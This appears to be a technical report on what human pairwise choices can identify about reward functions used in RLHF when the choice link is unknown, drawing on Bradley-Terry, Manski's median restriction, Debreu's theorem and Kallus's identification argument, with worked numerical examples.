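# Identifying reward functions from pairwise comparisons when the choice link is unknown

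## Pairwise comparisons, rewards and the choice link

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of large language models train reward models on human choices between pairs of responses, then use the scores to train the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Inferring scores from choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that the probability of picking the response with the higher reward is a logistic function of the difference in reward. This report covers what can be learned about the reward from the same choices when that function is unknown. Psychologists and economists worked on this question long before language models existed, because experimental subjects, shoppers and commuters also show their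 preferences by choosing.

### How choices become scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that developers collect comparisons mainly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A training set is a long list of such records, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

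To build the reward model, developers start from a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, only the output at the last token of the response counts. The network scores both responses, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

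−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one and 0.69 when the two scores are equal. When the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Its sum over the dataset is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. "Logistic training" refers to this procedure.

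Bradley-Terry reward models are still used in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system for conversational characters in which such models, initialized from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. The team also trained a model that reads both responses together and classifies which is better. This model gives a choice probability without assigning a reward to either response. The team used it to measure win rates but not to guide reinforcement learning.

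### The comparison model

The Bradley-Terry model is one case of a more general one. For two responses a and b to a prompt x,

P(a beats b) = F(r(x,a) − r(x,b)).

The choice link F is the function that turns a difference in reward into the probability that the better response wins. This difference is called the index, and the probability depends on the comparison only through it. Since one of the two responses has to win, F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so F(0) = 1/2. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) presents the classical models in this form, with F the distribution function of a random variable symmetric about zero.

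In the random-utility reading of the model, the person judging the pair experiences response a as worth r(x,a) + e_a and response b as worth r(x,b) + e_b, where the e terms are noise, for example from haste or a misread line. They pick a whenever the first sum is larger, which happens when e_b − e_a is smaller than r(x,a) − r(x,b). The probability of this is F evaluated at the reward difference, where F is the distribution function of e_b − e_a. Assuming a shape for F therefore means assuming something about the noise.

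The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explained that it appeals to economists because a single subject who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter who draws people at random from a population with fixed but differing tastes. In reward modeling, the same F can therefore describe one careless annotator or many careful annotators who disagree, and a single choice per pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

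Thurstone took the noise to be normal. If e_a and e_b are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2, and the choice probability is Φ of the reward difference divided by s√2, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Economists call this the probit model. Cattelan fits it to data from 303 Viennese students who compared universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 were undecided. The fitted values are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, on a scale that puts Stockholm at zero, so the modelled probability of choosing London over Paris is Φ(0.421), or 0.66. If the undecided are split evenly, London's observed share is also 0.66.

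The Bradley-Terry model needs noise with a type I extreme value distribution, whose distribution function is exp(−e^(−t)). Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the model from this noise by holding one noise term fixed and then averaging over it. If d is the reward of response a minus that of response b, then for a given noise term e_a, response b loses with probability exp(−e^(−(e_a + d))). The density of e_a is e^(−e_a) · exp(−e^(−e_a)). Substituting t = e^(−e_a) turns the average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function of d.

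People seem to prefer extreme value noise to normal noise mostly for convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defends the Bradley-Terry model as useful because it gives a simple loss, and treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. The one argument of principle comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed as an axiom that the odds between two options should not change when further options become available. The logistic form follows from this axiom. For pairs alone, the axiom means that odds multiply, so if a beats b at 2 to 1 and b beats c at 3 to 1, then a must beat c at 6 to 1. Thurstone's model gives about 6.4 to 1 here, and it is hard to tell by intuition which figure is right.

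The axiom also has a well-known problem. In McFadden's example, people who are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle are then offered a second bicycle in another colour. Under Luce's axiom the pony's share falls from a half to a third, though it should presumably stay at about a half. The example weakens the one principled reason for choosing the logistic link, but it does not refute the link for pairs, because pairwise data contain no choices among three options.

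### What the choices can settle

Identification concerns what unlimited data could determine. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the concept in econometrics, starts from everything one could learn about a population from unlimited data of the kind at hand. Here that means the exact choice probability for every pair that annotators might see. Two combinations of reward and link are observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities, so hiring more annotators cannot distinguish them. A feature of the reward is identified if all the observationally equivalent combinations that the model permits agree on it.

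Start with the case where F is known to be logistic. The function is strictly increasing, so one can invert it:

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a beats b.

This identifies the reward gap for every compared pair. Adding these gaps along a chain of comparisons gives the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt that the chain connects. The reward itself is identified only up to an additive constant for each prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the reward of every response to another changes no choice probability, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

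As Cattelan points out, two people can make exactly the same choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, applies this point to reward models. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no grounds for comparing a poem's reward with that of a piece of code. A trained network still gives both a score, but which one scores higher depends on the form of the network and how training happened to go, not on annotators' judgements.

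The scale of the reward comes from the link alone. Suppose that people choose response a over response b with probability 0.73. Under the logistic link this means a reward gap of log(0.73/0.27), which is 1.0. Under the standard normal link it means a gap of about 0.61. Both describe the same choices perfectly, and nothing in the choice probability for this pair favours either number. The same calculation at other probabilities gives:

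| Probability of choosing a | Gap, logistic link | Gap, standard normal link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |

The ratio varies from row to row, so the two links differ in more than their unit. Under the logistic link, a pair at 0.99 has a gap 11.3 times as large as a pair at 0.60, while under the normal link it is 9.2 times as large. The assumed link therefore also affects the spacing of the reward, meaning the relative sizes of its differences, not their signs.

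For any link F, doubling every reward and replacing F(t) with F(t/2) leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the unit of reward. The same problem arises in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which uses a model with normal noise and learns a separate noise level for every response. Multiplying all rewards and all noise levels by the same positive number leaves that model's choice probabilities unchanged. To solve this, the paper proposes using a different kind of data, the probability that a single response, judged alone, exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Under the normal model, those two probabilities identify both the reward and the noise level.

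### Linear rewards and three assumptions about the link

Much of the econometric work on this problem concerns a reward that is linear in known features, r(x,y) = β·φ(x,y). Here φ(x,y) is a list of numbers describing the prompt and the response, and β is a list of weights. Language models supply such features ready-made, for example the internal state at the end of the response, which in LLaMA 7B consists of 4,096 numbers by Liu and colleagues' count. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

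P(a beats b) = F(β·X), with X = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b).

X is the feature difference. Logistic training of such a model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A feature that depends on the prompt alone, such as its length, has a difference of zero in every pair, so comparisons cannot identify its weight. For the remaining features, if the link is known and no feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others, β is identified, including its length as a vector. Lewbel's proof is constructive: apply the inverse link to the choice probabilities and regress the result on X. With an unknown link, β and 2β are observationally equivalent, and the most one can hope for is the direction of β, the weight vector with its length ignored. (In a real reward model training usually adjusts the features along with the weights, so the linear case describes the last layer more than the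 whole network.)

How much the choices identify about β depends on what one assumes about F, and weaker assumptions identify less. There are three main options. The strongest is a known link, where the analyst fixes F, and with it the noise distribution, in advance. The common-link restriction is weaker. It assumes that one unknown increasing link applies to every comparison, so the noise can have almost any shape as long as the shape is the same for every prompt and pair. The weakest is the median restriction, which assumes only that the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. The noise can then vary from pair to pair and be, say, small for arithmetic and large for poetry. Each assumption implies the next, since the logistic function is one increasing link, and any increasing link that passes through one half at zero gives the better response a majority.

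*On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023) writes the median restriction as Med(ε | X) = 0, where ε is the noise in the comparison. This means that for any given feature difference, the noise is as likely to favour one response as the other. Charles Manski built the first estimator based on this kind of condition in 1975. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the common-link restriction to language models. It treats F as a completely unknown distribution function and the noise as independent of the prompt and the responses.

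A reward can be estimated under an unknown link by maximising the likelihood over the link and the reward together. The econometrician Stephen Cosslett proposed this in 1983, and one of Kallus's methods adapts it to policies (the models that produce the responses). *Sign-SZPO* (2025) instead trains a policy using only the signs of reward differences, on the ground that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood requires a known link and that recovering the true reward without one is "difficult, if not impossible". This is a fair description of logistic training but too strong as a general claim, given Cosslett's approach. Logistic training can still be useful when its link is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it then targets the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, and under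 some conditions the direction of β is still correct.

### Rates of convergence

Identification concerns what unlimited data would reveal. Real datasets are finite, so the error also depends on the estimator's rate of convergence, which is how fast it approaches its target as the data grow. At the root-n rate, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, n, and at the cube-root rate, in proportion to one over the cube root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons at the root-n rate and 1,000 times as many at the cube-root rate.

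Logistic regression with a fixed number of features converges at the root-n rate, while Manski's estimator, which relies on the median restriction, converges at the slower cube-root rate. A rate describes how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is to begin with. That error is measured from the value the estimator converges to, which may not be the true value if the link is wrong. Suppose logistic regression with a wrong link converges to a direction that is off by 0.05, while a cube-root estimator has a typical error of 0.1 at 1,000 comparisons. The cube-root estimator's error falls to 0.05 at about 8,000 comparisons and keeps shrinking after that.

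## What majority choices alone identify

In exchange for its slow rate, Manski's estimator assumes very little about the noise. Write d for the reward difference r(x,a) − r(x,b) and ε for the noise e_b − e_a, so that the annotator picks a when ε < d. The median restriction is

P(ε < 0 | x, a, b) = 1/2 for every prompt and pair.

This fixes one point of the noise distribution and leaves the rest free. If d is positive, then

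P(a beats b) = P(ε < d) = 1/2 + P(0 ≤ ε < d).

The last term is positive as long as the noise has some chance of landing just above zero, which Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, include among their assumptions. If d is negative, the same step gives a probability below one half, and if d is zero it gives exactly one half. So

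sign(P(a beats b) − 1/2) = sign(r(x,a) − r(x,b)).

Majority choices identify only how the reward orders the responses to each prompt. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6. If the noise is normal with mean zero, a reward gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 11.8 produces this probability, and so does a gap of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.118. Each pair may have its own standard deviation, so the noise can be adjusted in this way for all pairs at once. Any two rewards that order the responses to each prompt in the same way are therefore observationally equivalent. Researchers learn no more about the reward from a 99% majority than from a 51% majority, unless they also record something else, such as how long each choice took.

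The choices can violate the restriction only by forming a cycle. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward function fits, because the three reward differences would all have to be positive and yet sum to zero. Such a cycle can arise even when each annotator's ranking is consistent, if the rankings differ between annotators.

### Majorities and averages

In 1988 Manski compared five assumptions about the noise in a linear model of binary choice. Applied to paired comparisons, his results are:

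| Assumption | What the choices identify about β |
|---|---|
| The noise has mean zero for every feature difference | Nothing |
| The noise has median zero (or another fixed quantile at zero) for every feature difference | The direction, if feature differences vary enough |
| The choice probability depends on the features only through the index | The direction up to a reversal of sign, if feature differences vary enough |
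| The noise has the same unknown distribution for every feature difference | The direction, if feature differences vary enough |
| The noise has the same known distribution for every feature difference | β including its length, if no feature is redundant |

The first row is surprising, because a zero mean is enough in ordinary linear regression. To see why it isn't enough here, suppose response a contains a joke. Sixty percent of annotators find the joke mildly funny and value response a one point above response b. The other forty percent find it offensive and value response a four points below response b. Response a wins 60% of comparisons, but its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. The reward difference is therefore +1 if the noise has median zero and −1 if it has mean zero.

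The choices do not determine the average advantage. If the offended annotators valued a only 0.4 points below b, everyone would choose as before and the average advantage would be +0.44. For any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, moving one group's valuations far enough without changing their sign can produce any average, so mean-zero noise is compatible with every reward.

The median restriction avoids this problem partly by defining the reward difference as the median valuation. A developer who cares about the offended minority may well prefer an average over people. The mean and median agree when the noise is symmetric about zero, as it is if e_a and e_b are independent draws from one distribution, whatever its shape. The median restriction is most plausible for responses of a similar kind and least plausible when one of them polarises its readers.

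A different kind of data can make averages recoverable. Magnac and Maurin (2008), in *Partial Identification in Monotone Binary Models*, study choices that also depend on a variable unrelated to the noise once the other covariates are held fixed, such as the price in a survey of willingness to pay. The counterpart for language models would be a randomly drawn bonus for choosing b. By varying the bonus widely enough, an experimenter could measure how strongly annotators favour a, and so compute the average. Magnac and Maurin show that when such a variable takes only a few values, and some further conditions hold, the weights lie in a bounded convex set. Ordinary preference datasets contain no such variable.

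*Partial Independence in Nonseparable Models* (Masten and Poirier, 2016) quotes a passage in which Manski imagines a sceptic objecting to fixing a single quantile by asking, "Why this quantile but not others?" In paired comparisons, the median is the only quantile that a rule can set to zero for every ordered pair, because swapping the labels a and b reverses the sign of the noise.

Masten and Poirier also work out which kinds of dependence between the noise and the type of comparison a fixed quantile allows. Under the median restriction, as the noise moves from strongly favouring a to strongly favouring b, the share of poetry comparisons must either stay constant or both rise and fall. It can be high at both extremes, for example, because judgements of poetry are more erratic. It cannot rise steadily, because the noise in poetry comparisons would then lean towards b. Masten and Poirier suggest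 that empirical researchers may dislike having the share both rise and fall, but this seems reasonable for annotation, since some tasks are noisier than others. The bigger worry is noise that leans one way, which the median restriction rules out.

### Position bias

Annotators may favour whichever response they see first. If a developer always shows the new model's answer first, a preference for the first position produces the same data as a real advantage of the new model. Randomising the order separates the two effects. Kallus assumes data that are symmetric in the two responses, and suggests shuffling them before scoring. The shuffle has to happen before the annotator sees the pair, because shuffling the stored records afterwards makes the dataset look symmetric but leaves the bias in it.

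How much randomising the response order helps depends on the form of the bias. Suppose a fifth of annotators always pick the first response. With random ordering, a true choice probability of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. Every probability moves towards one half without crossing it, so the majority choice in each pair stays the same.

Suppose instead that the first position adds 1 point to a response's value. If the noise is symmetric, the better response still wins a majority once both orders are pooled, but with skewed noise it may not. For example, let a and b be equally good responses, and let ε fall below −1 with probability 0.1 and below 1 with probability 0.7, which is compatible with a median of zero. Response a then wins 70% of the time when shown first and 10% when shown second, or 40% overall if each order is used equally often. A slightly better response could therefore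 win less than half of the pooled comparisons. Recording the order and treating it as one more feature with its own weight solves this problem, because the median restriction still holds within each order.

Randomising the position of responses does not remove biases tied to their content or form. If annotators skim and favour the longer answer, that answer has the same advantage in either position. A reward that values length, with median-zero noise, is observationally equivalent to a reward that ignores length, with noise that favours longer answers. Choosing between the two requires outside evidence about quality.

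### When the direction of a linear reward is identified

For a linear reward with weights β, the majority picks a when β·X > 0 and b when β·X < 0, where X is the features of a minus those of b. The points where β·X = 0 form a plane through the origin (a line if there are two features) that separates the two outcomes. Another weight vector γ with a different direction also has a dividing plane through the origin, and β and γ predict opposite majorities in the wedges between the two planes.

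If feature differences fall in these wedges with positive probability, unlimited data would reveal the majority choices there and rule out γ. If they never do, β and γ predict the same majority for every pair that occurs, and with suitable noise they are observationally equivalent. The direction of β is therefore identified exactly when, for every rival direction, feature differences fall in the corresponding wedges with positive probability.

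Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data*, gives two conditions that guarantee this. He uses yes-or-no outcomes for the same people in two periods and the change in each person's features between them. Each person's fixed disposition cancels out, just as a constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels out of a comparison. The rank condition requires that the feature differences do not all lie in one plane through the origin. The support condition requires at least one feature with a non-zero weight whose difference can take any real value, with positive density, whatever the other differences are.

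To see why these are enough, call that feature's difference Z, suppose its weight is positive and hold the other differences fixed. Under β, response a wins the majority once Z exceeds some threshold. There are three cases for the rival:

- If γ also gives Z a positive weight, it has a threshold of its own. The rank condition ensures that the two thresholds differ for some share of the other differences, and by the support condition Z sometimes falls between them.
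- If γ gives Z a negative weight, the two disagree whenever Z is large enough.
- If γ gives Z no weight, its prediction stays the same as Z crosses β's threshold, while β's prediction changes.

As Manski notes, the rank condition alone, which is enough under a logistic link, only bounds the direction here.

Text features can fail either condition. The rank condition fails if one feature duplicates another, or if two features always change together, for example because every response with a code block also has a heading. The support condition is harder to meet. Flags such as "contains a refusal" have only a few possible differences, and word counts are whole numbers. Even a language model's internal states, which look continuous, give only finitely many feature differences, because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many responses.

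In principle, the support condition is stronger than necessary, because feature differences only need to fill a small region around one point of the true dividing plane. A rival direction with the same plane must be the exact reverse of β's, and it predicts every majority wrongly. A rival with a different plane has a nonzero index somewhere on the part of the true plane inside the region. At that point, a small enough step across the true plane changes β's prediction but not the rival's, so the rival is wrong on one side. The most useful pairs are therefore close calls that involve many different trade-offs. Pairs in which one response is better on every feature contribute little.

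With thousands of features, though, close calls of every kind are hard to come by. As Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out, any real sample contains finitely many feature differences, even if unlimited data would identify the direction. Each one cuts the space of weights in two, and together n of them cut a space of K weights into at most

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, K−1)]

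cones, where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. All the weights in a cone predict the same majorities. Three feature differences cut a plane into six cones. When n is no larger than K the formula gives 2^n, which means that if the feature differences are linearly independent, every possible pattern of majorities fits some weight vector. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the majorities on 4,096 such pairs could not contradict a linear reward, whatever they were.

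### The cone that remains

Suppose that a reward depends on the number of correct facts in a response, with true weight 3, and the number of worked examples, with true weight 2. Annotators see only two kinds of pair. In one, response a has one more fact and one fewer example, so X = (1, −1), and a wins the majority. The weight on facts must then exceed the weight on examples. In the other, a has one fewer fact and two more examples, so X = (−1, 2), and a wins again. Two examples must then outweigh one fact. Together the majorities put the ratio of the example weight to the fact weight between 0.5 and 1:

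```
weight on
examples
 5 |         o.........o
 4 |       o...T...o
 3 |     o.....o
 2 |   o.T.o
 1 | o.o
 0 +------------------------ weight on facts
   0   2   4   6   8   10
```

The dots fill the cone of admissible weights, the circles mark its edges, and T marks the true direction. More comparisons of the same two kinds would not narrow the cone.

A cone can still be enough to predict new choices. In *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, Horowitz and Lee (2026) fix one weight at 1 and compute the smallest and largest index that the admissible weights allow for a new case. Each bound comes from a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With the weight on facts fixed at 1, a new pair with X = (1, 1) has an index between 1.5 and 2, so response a should win. A pair with X = (−2, 3) has an index between −0.5 and 1, so either response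 could be better. Horowitz and Lee leave such cases unclassified and prove that doing so minimises the worst-case regret, provided that abstaining has no larger worst-case regret than either guess. A reward model still scores such a pair, and its ranking then depends on how the model was built and trained.

Finer features narrow the cone. *Binary choice models with discrete regressors* (Komarova, 2013) derives the tightest possible bounds when all features are discrete, and its formulas help analyse how the bounds change as one feature's values become denser. In the example, if annotators saw every trade of up to ten facts against up to ten examples, the ratio could be bounded between 0.625 and 0.7 from the majority choices, even without using exact ties.

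A tie would be more informative than a strict majority. At the true weights, the pair with X = (−2, 3) has an index of zero, so annotators split evenly. Under the median restriction, an even split implies an equation, here 3 × (example weight) = 2 × (fact weight), which identifies the direction. In general, each independent tie removes one dimension from the set of admissible directions, as Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023) show in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper.

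Economists disagree about whether to rely on ties. Khan and colleagues argue that discrete features can leave many people exactly indifferent, and that these people matter most for policy because they respond first to any change. Horowitz and Lee assume that ties do not occur, because an estimated share is almost never exactly one half, even when the true share is. Horowitz and Lee's caution seems right for language-model data, because an even split among 100 annotators is nearly as likely when the true probability is 0.52 as when it is 0.50.

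### Rankings and flexible rewards

Without features, each response has its own reward, and the majorities identify only the ranking of a fixed list of responses to one prompt. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same majorities as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. If annotators skip some pairs, even the ranking can be incomplete. For example, if a beats both b and c but annotators never compare b with c, the order of b and c remains unknown.

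This limit does not apply to a linear reward. Once its direction is identified, so is every reward difference up to a common unit, and therefore the spacing. Signs alone can reveal relative sizes because linearity imposes the same exchange rate between facts and examples on every pair, and majority choices at many different trade-offs narrow down that rate. The spacing is therefore only as credible as the assumption of linearity.

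If the reward may be any function of the prompt and response, one can apply a different strictly increasing transformation to each prompt's rewards without changing the sign of any reward difference between responses to the same prompt. Kallus makes a similar point about policies trained on comparisons. In the usual classes of smooth functions, one can add a small bump to the index that changes its shape but not its sign anywhere. He concludes that the median restriction cannot generally identify, even up to scale, anything much more complex than a linear index. Kallus still sees practical value in training a policy to match the signs. That policy would be optimal for some reward that ranks each pair of responses the same way as the true reward, though it may differ from the policy that the true reward would produce.

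## What a shared but unknown link identifies

The size of a majority carries no information under the median restriction, because every pair may have its own noise. Under the common-link restriction it does, because the same unknown, strictly increasing link F applies to every comparison. A higher probability can then only come from a larger reward difference. Leaving the prompt out of the notation,

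P(a beats b) > P(c beats d) exactly when r(a) − r(b) > r(c) − r(d).

If annotators pick a over b 80% of the time and c over d 70% of the time, then the reward gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d, whatever the shape of F. This holds even if the two pairs belong to different prompts.

Davidson and Marschak (1958) used this equivalence to define a utility function in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. The technique came from psychophysics, where researchers since Gustav Fechner had built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. An adage in that field holds that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never. The same exception applies to choices. Everyone prefers 6 cents to 5 cents and a fortune to nothing, so both probabilities are 1, even though theSecond gap is much larger. Probabilities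 therefore rank gaps only among pairs on which annotators sometimes choose differently.

Economists long doubted that choices could reveal anything about the size of a preference. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) trace this history in *Choice-based cardinal utility* and quote R. G. D. Allen, who wrote in 1935 that an ordering of preference intensities "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and that only introspection or questioning could support it. Allen was right about a single choice, which shows only the direction of a preference, but choice frequencies also carry information about its size if the link is the same for every comparison.

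Baccelli (2023) points out in *Ordinal utility differences* that some gaps are comparable even without a shared link. If a ranks above b and b above c, the gap between a and c contains the gap between a and b, so it must be larger. The shared link also lets us compare gaps when neither contains the other, such as the gap between a and b and the gap between b and c.

### Debreu's theorem

Suppose that r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d). Adding r(b) − r(c) to both sides gives r(a) − r(c) ≥ r(b) − r(d). Under a shared link, choice probabilities must therefore satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition:

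if P(a beats b) ≥ P(c beats d), then P(a beats c) ≥ P(b beats d).

Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, c beats d 60%, a beats c 55% and b beats d 65%. These majorities fit the ranking a, b, c, d, so they satisfy the median restriction. But 70 is greater than 60 while 55 is less than 65, so no reward combined with a shared link of any shape can produce all four numbers. Choices can therefore violate the common-link restriction without forming a cycle.

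The economist Gerard Debreu worked on the converse in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He looked for conditions under which choice probabilities must come from differences in some utility. As Davidson and Marschak state his result, three conditions are enough:

- The probabilities satisfy the quadruple condition.
- The options are rich. If b beats a with probability at most q, and c beats a with probability at least q, then some option d beats a with probability exactly q.
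- P(a beats c) depends continuously on P(a beats b) and P(b beats c).

Under these conditions, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities. Any two such functions, u and v, satisfy v = k·u + c for some positive k and constant c, so the reward is identified up to its unit and zero point. The same is true when the link is known but its scale is unspecified.

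Midpoints are the easiest way to see the role of richness. Davidson and Marschak call c a stochastic midpoint of a and b if P(a beats c) = P(c beats b). Under a shared link, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so r(c) lies exactly halfway between r(a) and r(b). If we set r(b) = 0 and r(a) = 1, the midpoint gets 1/2, the midpoints of the two halves get 1/4 and 3/4, and so on. Any other response between a and b falls between two neighbouring marks on this scale, and we can make the marks as close together as we like. Each step only compares two probabilities, so we don't need to know the formula for F.

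This uniqueness depends on the assumption that choice probabilities depend on reward differences. The reward is therefore what Baccelli and Mongin call relatively cardinal, meaning that it is unique up to scale and shift only within a given format of representation. If v = e^r, the same choice probabilities are an increasing function of the ratio v(a)/v(b). The Bradley-Terry model is often written this way, as v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4 become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, with no change in any choice. A developer who wants to read twice the gap as twice the benefit to users needs an argument that goes beyond the choices.

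### Two short lists of rewards

With only a few responses the choices sometimes identify the spacing exactly and sometimes barely restrict it. Take four responses to one prompt, a, b, c and d, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4. If the true link happens to be logistic, the choice probabilities are:

| Comparison | True gap | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| b over a | 1 | 0.73 |
| c over b | 1 | 0.73 |
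| c over a | 2 | 0.88 |
| d over c | 2 | 0.88 |
| d over b | 3 | 0.95 |
| d over a | 4 | 0.98 |

An analyst who knows the probabilities, but not the gaps or the link, can recover the rewards up to scale. Since b beats a exactly as often as c beats b, those two gaps are equal. Call each gap g, so that c lies 2g above a. Since d beats c exactly as often as c beats a, d lies 2g above c. The rewards are therefore 0, g, 2g and 4g, which are in the same proportions as the true list.

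The spacing determines the link, which takes the values 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98 at gaps of g, 2g, 3g and 4g. The logarithms of the corresponding odds rise in equal steps, as a logistic link requires. Under a normal link, the steps would be unequal. Matzkin (2021) explains more generally in *Nonparametric Identification* that when a function is identified without a parametric form, one can test a parametric form by comparing the parametric and nonparametric results.

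Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2.5. The gaps are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, all different. The only thing the choices reveal about the spacing is that the upper gap exceeds the lower one. Davidson and Marschak treat the general case. With the bottom reward set to 0 and the top to 1, their inequalities allow the middle reward any value between 0 and 1/2. Its true value on this scale is 0.4. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 would fit equally well, with a link that takes the value 0.73 at 1, 0.82 at 9 and 0.92 at 10. This link looks odd because it is nearly flat over a long stretch and then rises steeply, but the common-link restriction allows it.

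The exact recovery of 0, 1, 2 and 4 is also fragile. If the top reward is 4.1 instead of 4, d beats c slightly more often than c beats a. The equation then becomes an inequality, and every value above 4g for the top response fits the choices. Estimated probabilities raise the same difficulty, because samples never establish an exact tie.

Adding more responses solves this problem better than adding more votes. If we add a response with reward 3, the steps from 0 to 3 are equal. The gap of 1.1 between this response and the top one is between g and 2g, so the top reward is between 4g and 5g. Adding another response with reward 0.5 splits the lowest step in half and tightens the bounds to 4g and 4.5g.

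### The argument from Cauchy's equation

Kallus proves a modern version of the result, for many prompts at once and with finitely many possible responses to each. Let r be the true reward and s a rival that implies the same choice probabilities, with a link G of its own. For every pair that annotators may see, F(true gap) = G(rival gap). Because F is increasing, one can invert it and write

true gap = m(rival gap),

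where m is an increasing function. The shared link enters here. If each pair had a different link, each pair would also have a different m, and the argument could go no further.

Next, take three responses to one prompt and suppose that annotators may see all three pairs. Let u be the rival's gap between the first response and the second, and v its gap between the second and the third. Gaps add up along a chain, so the rival's gap between the first and the third is u + v. The true gaps add up in the same way, which gives

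m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Kallus needs it to hold for many values of u and v, so he assumes richness. This means that for every rival, every gap u within its range and every v below some fixed size, some prompt has three responses with consecutive gaps u and v, as long as u + v is also within the range. Small values of v are enough because one can cut a large gap into many small steps and add them up. If both links are strictly increasing, it is also enough for the true reward to have this variety of gaps, since the argument also works with r and s swapped.

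The equation implies that m is a straight line through zero. Setting u = v gives m(2u) = 2m(u), so doubling a rival gap doubles the true gap. The same reasoning shows that multiplying a rival gap by any fraction multiplies the true gap by that fraction. Because m is increasing, this also holds for the real numbers between fractions. (Without that condition, Cauchy's equation has other, highly irregular solutions.) Every true gap is therefore the same multiple k of the corresponding rival gap.

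It remains to get from gaps back to rewards. Kallus assumes that annotators have some chance of seeing any two responses that the reference model might give to a prompt. Fixing one response per prompt as a baseline then yields

r(x,y) = k·s(x,y) + c(x),

with one k for all prompts and a constant c(x) for each. Kallus needs nothing more, because neither k nor c(x) affects the policy he wants to learn, which maximises reward within a fixed limit on how far it may move from the reference model.

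Three responses to a prompt are needed because with only two there is no chain to add up. The only remaining constraint, as Kallus notes, is that m(−t) = −m(t), which comes from swapping the two responses. For example, cubing every reward gap and replacing F(t) with F(∛t) would turn gaps of 1 and 2 into 1 and 8 without changing any choice probability. Unless something else restricts the reward, a dataset with exactly two responses per prompt therefore identifies the ranking of the gaps but not their relative sizes, however many prompts it contains.

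The variety of gap sizes matters for a similar reason. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 have gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Cauchy's equation then holds at a single point and requires only that the new values of the two smaller gaps add up to the new value of the largest, so new values of 1, 9 and 10 satisfy it. In practice gaps never fill an interval, so Kallus's condition is best read as a limiting case in which the bounds on the spacing have shrunk to zero.

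### Restrictions on the reward in place of a third response

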